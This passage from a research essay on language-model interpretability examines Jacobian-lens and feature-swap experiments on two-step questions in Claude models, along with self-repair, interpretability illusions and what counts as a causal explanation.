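Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested many more questions with a different method, the Jacobian lens. It finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary, such as "spider", by estimating how much a small change in each activation at a given layer would change the model's tendency to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. If increasing an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "spider" by 0.02 in one context and by 0.04 in another, the average effect is 3 per unit of change. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts so that the direction reflects the model's general tendency to mention spiders rather than effects specific to one sentence.

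When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its activations had a high value along the "spider" direction, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that matched the new concept became the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

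Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", and exchanging it for "ant" worked by bringing in some of "6", both exchanges should work at the same depth. The directions also do more than promote particular words. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "long" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

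### Parallel routes and self-repair

Even when a network uses an intermediate step, other routes to the same answer complicate the evidence. A direct link in one of the graphs may be indirect in the model, because a feature in the imitation can influence every later layer at once. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", an analysis with single-layer features showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several steps, but the cross-layer features did not show this interaction. Part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin might likewise pass through Texas in Haiku itself.

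When researchers remove a component from a network, later components may make up for the loss. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The sizes of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions, and few strong links had no effect. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, which would have been the same if later layers had made up for exactly half of every loss. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the loss they made up for.

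Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives more direct evidence that later layers can rebuild a concept. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations on prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part made up of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens values at their original levels, this fell to 6%. So in most cases where swapping the remainder worked, it seems to have done so by causing later layers to write the new concept along the lens directions.

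The same process could undo a removal. If researchers erase "Texas" in one layer but leave "Dallas" in place, a later layer may compute "Texas" again. An unchanged answer would then be poor evidence that the model didn't use "Texas".

### Waking an inactive path

A successful intervention on a direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that exchanging values along a direction can have the intended effect by activating a path that is otherwise inactive.

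Suppose a layer has three units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), where *x* is 1 for Texas and 3 for California. The next layer does not use the first unit. It doubles the second and adds the third, so its output is *x*. Take the direction that weights the first two units equally. Their average is 0.5 for Texas and 1.5 for California. To give the Texas run California's value along this direction, we add 1 to both units, which changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for California.

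Yet the first unit never affects the output, and the second is zero on every ordinary input. Copying either one alone from the California run does not change the output. The intervention works because the first unit differs between the states and the direction links it to the second, which can affect the output. The third unit, which normally determines the output, stays at 1 throughout. Makelov and colleagues reported directions like this in GPT-2, for example when the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

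In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that explanations that seem good can also count as illusions by this definition, and that the cases in GPT-2 resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Their argument has some merit. If networks spread features over many units, most directions will have some part that later layers don't read, so having such a part can't be enough to disqualify a direction. A better reason for suspicion is that the intervention produces activations that ordinary inputs don't, like the 1 in the second unit.

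Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to push a feature well beyond its typical values when it was absent from the prompt. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why typical values are too weak. But in the swap from Texas to California, activating a feature this strongly might also trigger a path that the original Dallas prompt never uses. This is less of a concern for the exchanges along lens directions, because most of them didn't need extra strength.

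### Detecting and steering

A feature can also detect a concept well without controlling the behaviour being explained. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming an author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through.

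The lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all four. But when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", only the first two kinds of answer changed. The model now gave the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages. So the model had an internal state for "Spanish" while it was writing Spanish, but that state didn't explain why it wrote in that language.

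The converse can also happen. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet the lens found almost no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed one answer from "46" to "65". The number directions therefore influence the line length that the model reports, but they don't detect the count it uses to break lines.

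In the two-step questions, unlike in the language tasks, both kinds of evidence identify the same state. The lens detects "spider", and replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer.

### Whether Texas explains "Austin"

If the direct route from Dallas would have been enough to produce "Austin" without the Texas step, would it still be right to say that Haiku produced "Austin" because it represented Texas?

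As an example with invented numbers, suppose the "Texas" features add 4 to the score for "Austin" and the direct route adds 1.5. "Sacramento" has a score of 1, and "California" features would add another 4.

| "Texas" features | Austin | Sacramento | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.5 | 1 | Austin |
| Absent | 1.5 | 1 | Austin |
| Reversed (−1 times normal) | −2.5 | 1 | Sacramento |
| Replaced by "California" | 1.5 | 5 | Sacramento |

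In this model, the direct route is enough to produce "Austin". Yet the answer still changes when the "Texas" features are reversed or replaced with "California", the kinds of intervention that Lindsey and colleagues made. Their success therefore doesn't rule out a sufficient direct route. Ruling one out would require setting the "Texas" features to their level on prompts that don't involve Texas, rather than reversing or replacing them, and preventing later layers from restoring them.

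Whether the "Texas" features explain the answer "Austin" depends on the alternative considered. They explain why the model answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" if the alternative is that it had registered California. If it had registered no state at all, it would still answer "Austin", but less confidently. With only these two candidates, the probability of "Austin" would fall from about 99% to 62%.

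A second route is less of a problem for program explanation. "It registered Texas" programs for "Austin" if, on prompts that ask for a state's capital, nearly all the patterns that register Texas lead to "Austin". This can be true even if a shortcut from Dallas is sufficient to produce the answer. But the patterns need to come from other prompts too, such as ones about Houston or El Paso, and the Dallas study examines a single prompt. The shortcut also doesn't revive Kim's exclusion argument, which concerns a state and its own realiser, not two separate routes.

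Some evidence suggests that shortcuts in later models are usually too weak to produce the answer alone. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, across a range of layers, but spared those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. If shortcuts were enough to produce the answers, accuracy should have fallen less. However, this method removes much more than the intermediate concept. It may erase what the question asks for, or what a shortcut itself relies on, so it can't show whether a shortcut would be enough in the Dallas example.

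### One answer and a general ability

The swap on the Dallas prompt mainly helps explain why Haiku said "Austin" in that case. Explaining how Haiku answers two-step questions in general requires a sample of questions that nobody selected for their clear results, and some account of the failures. The 30% of swaps that failed in Sonnet 4.5 might have failed because the model used shortcuts, or because the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

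*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi et al., 2026) matches claims of this sort to evidence using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual. Observing that "Texas" features are active on the Dallas prompt supports only an association. Interventions support claims about how an edit changes the output on average over the prompts tested, such as the 70% figure for Sonnet 4.5. Claims about how the model would have answered a particular prompt under a change that nobody made are counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues regard these as largely unverifiable without controlled data.

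This requirement still applies to a network, even though researchers can rerun the same prompt with any edit they like, because a rerun shows only what happens under that edit. The claim "If Haiku had registered California, it would have said 'Sacramento'" also requires the edit to reproduce the state Haiku would have been in if it had registered California on that prompt. The Oakland prompt supplies a natural pattern for California, but that pattern doesn't naturally occur alongside Dallas.

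A structural explanation of the general ability would show that many questions draw on one shared state. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing "France" with "China" in the model's internal state on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to China's in each case, as we would expect if "France" were a common causal factor in Davies's sense. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, and tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The present-tense form of structural explanation is therefore better supported for countries than for small numbers, which the model may handle in another way or represent in a form that the lens does not detect.

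These studies provide little evidence about the historical form, because they examine finished models. Training text about Dallas could have strengthened both the shortcut and the step through Texas, since both lead to "Austin". The two routes should give different results for a small Texan town that writers seldom mention alongside Austin. A model with only shortcuts would often get the state capital wrong when asked about that town, even if it could name the state.
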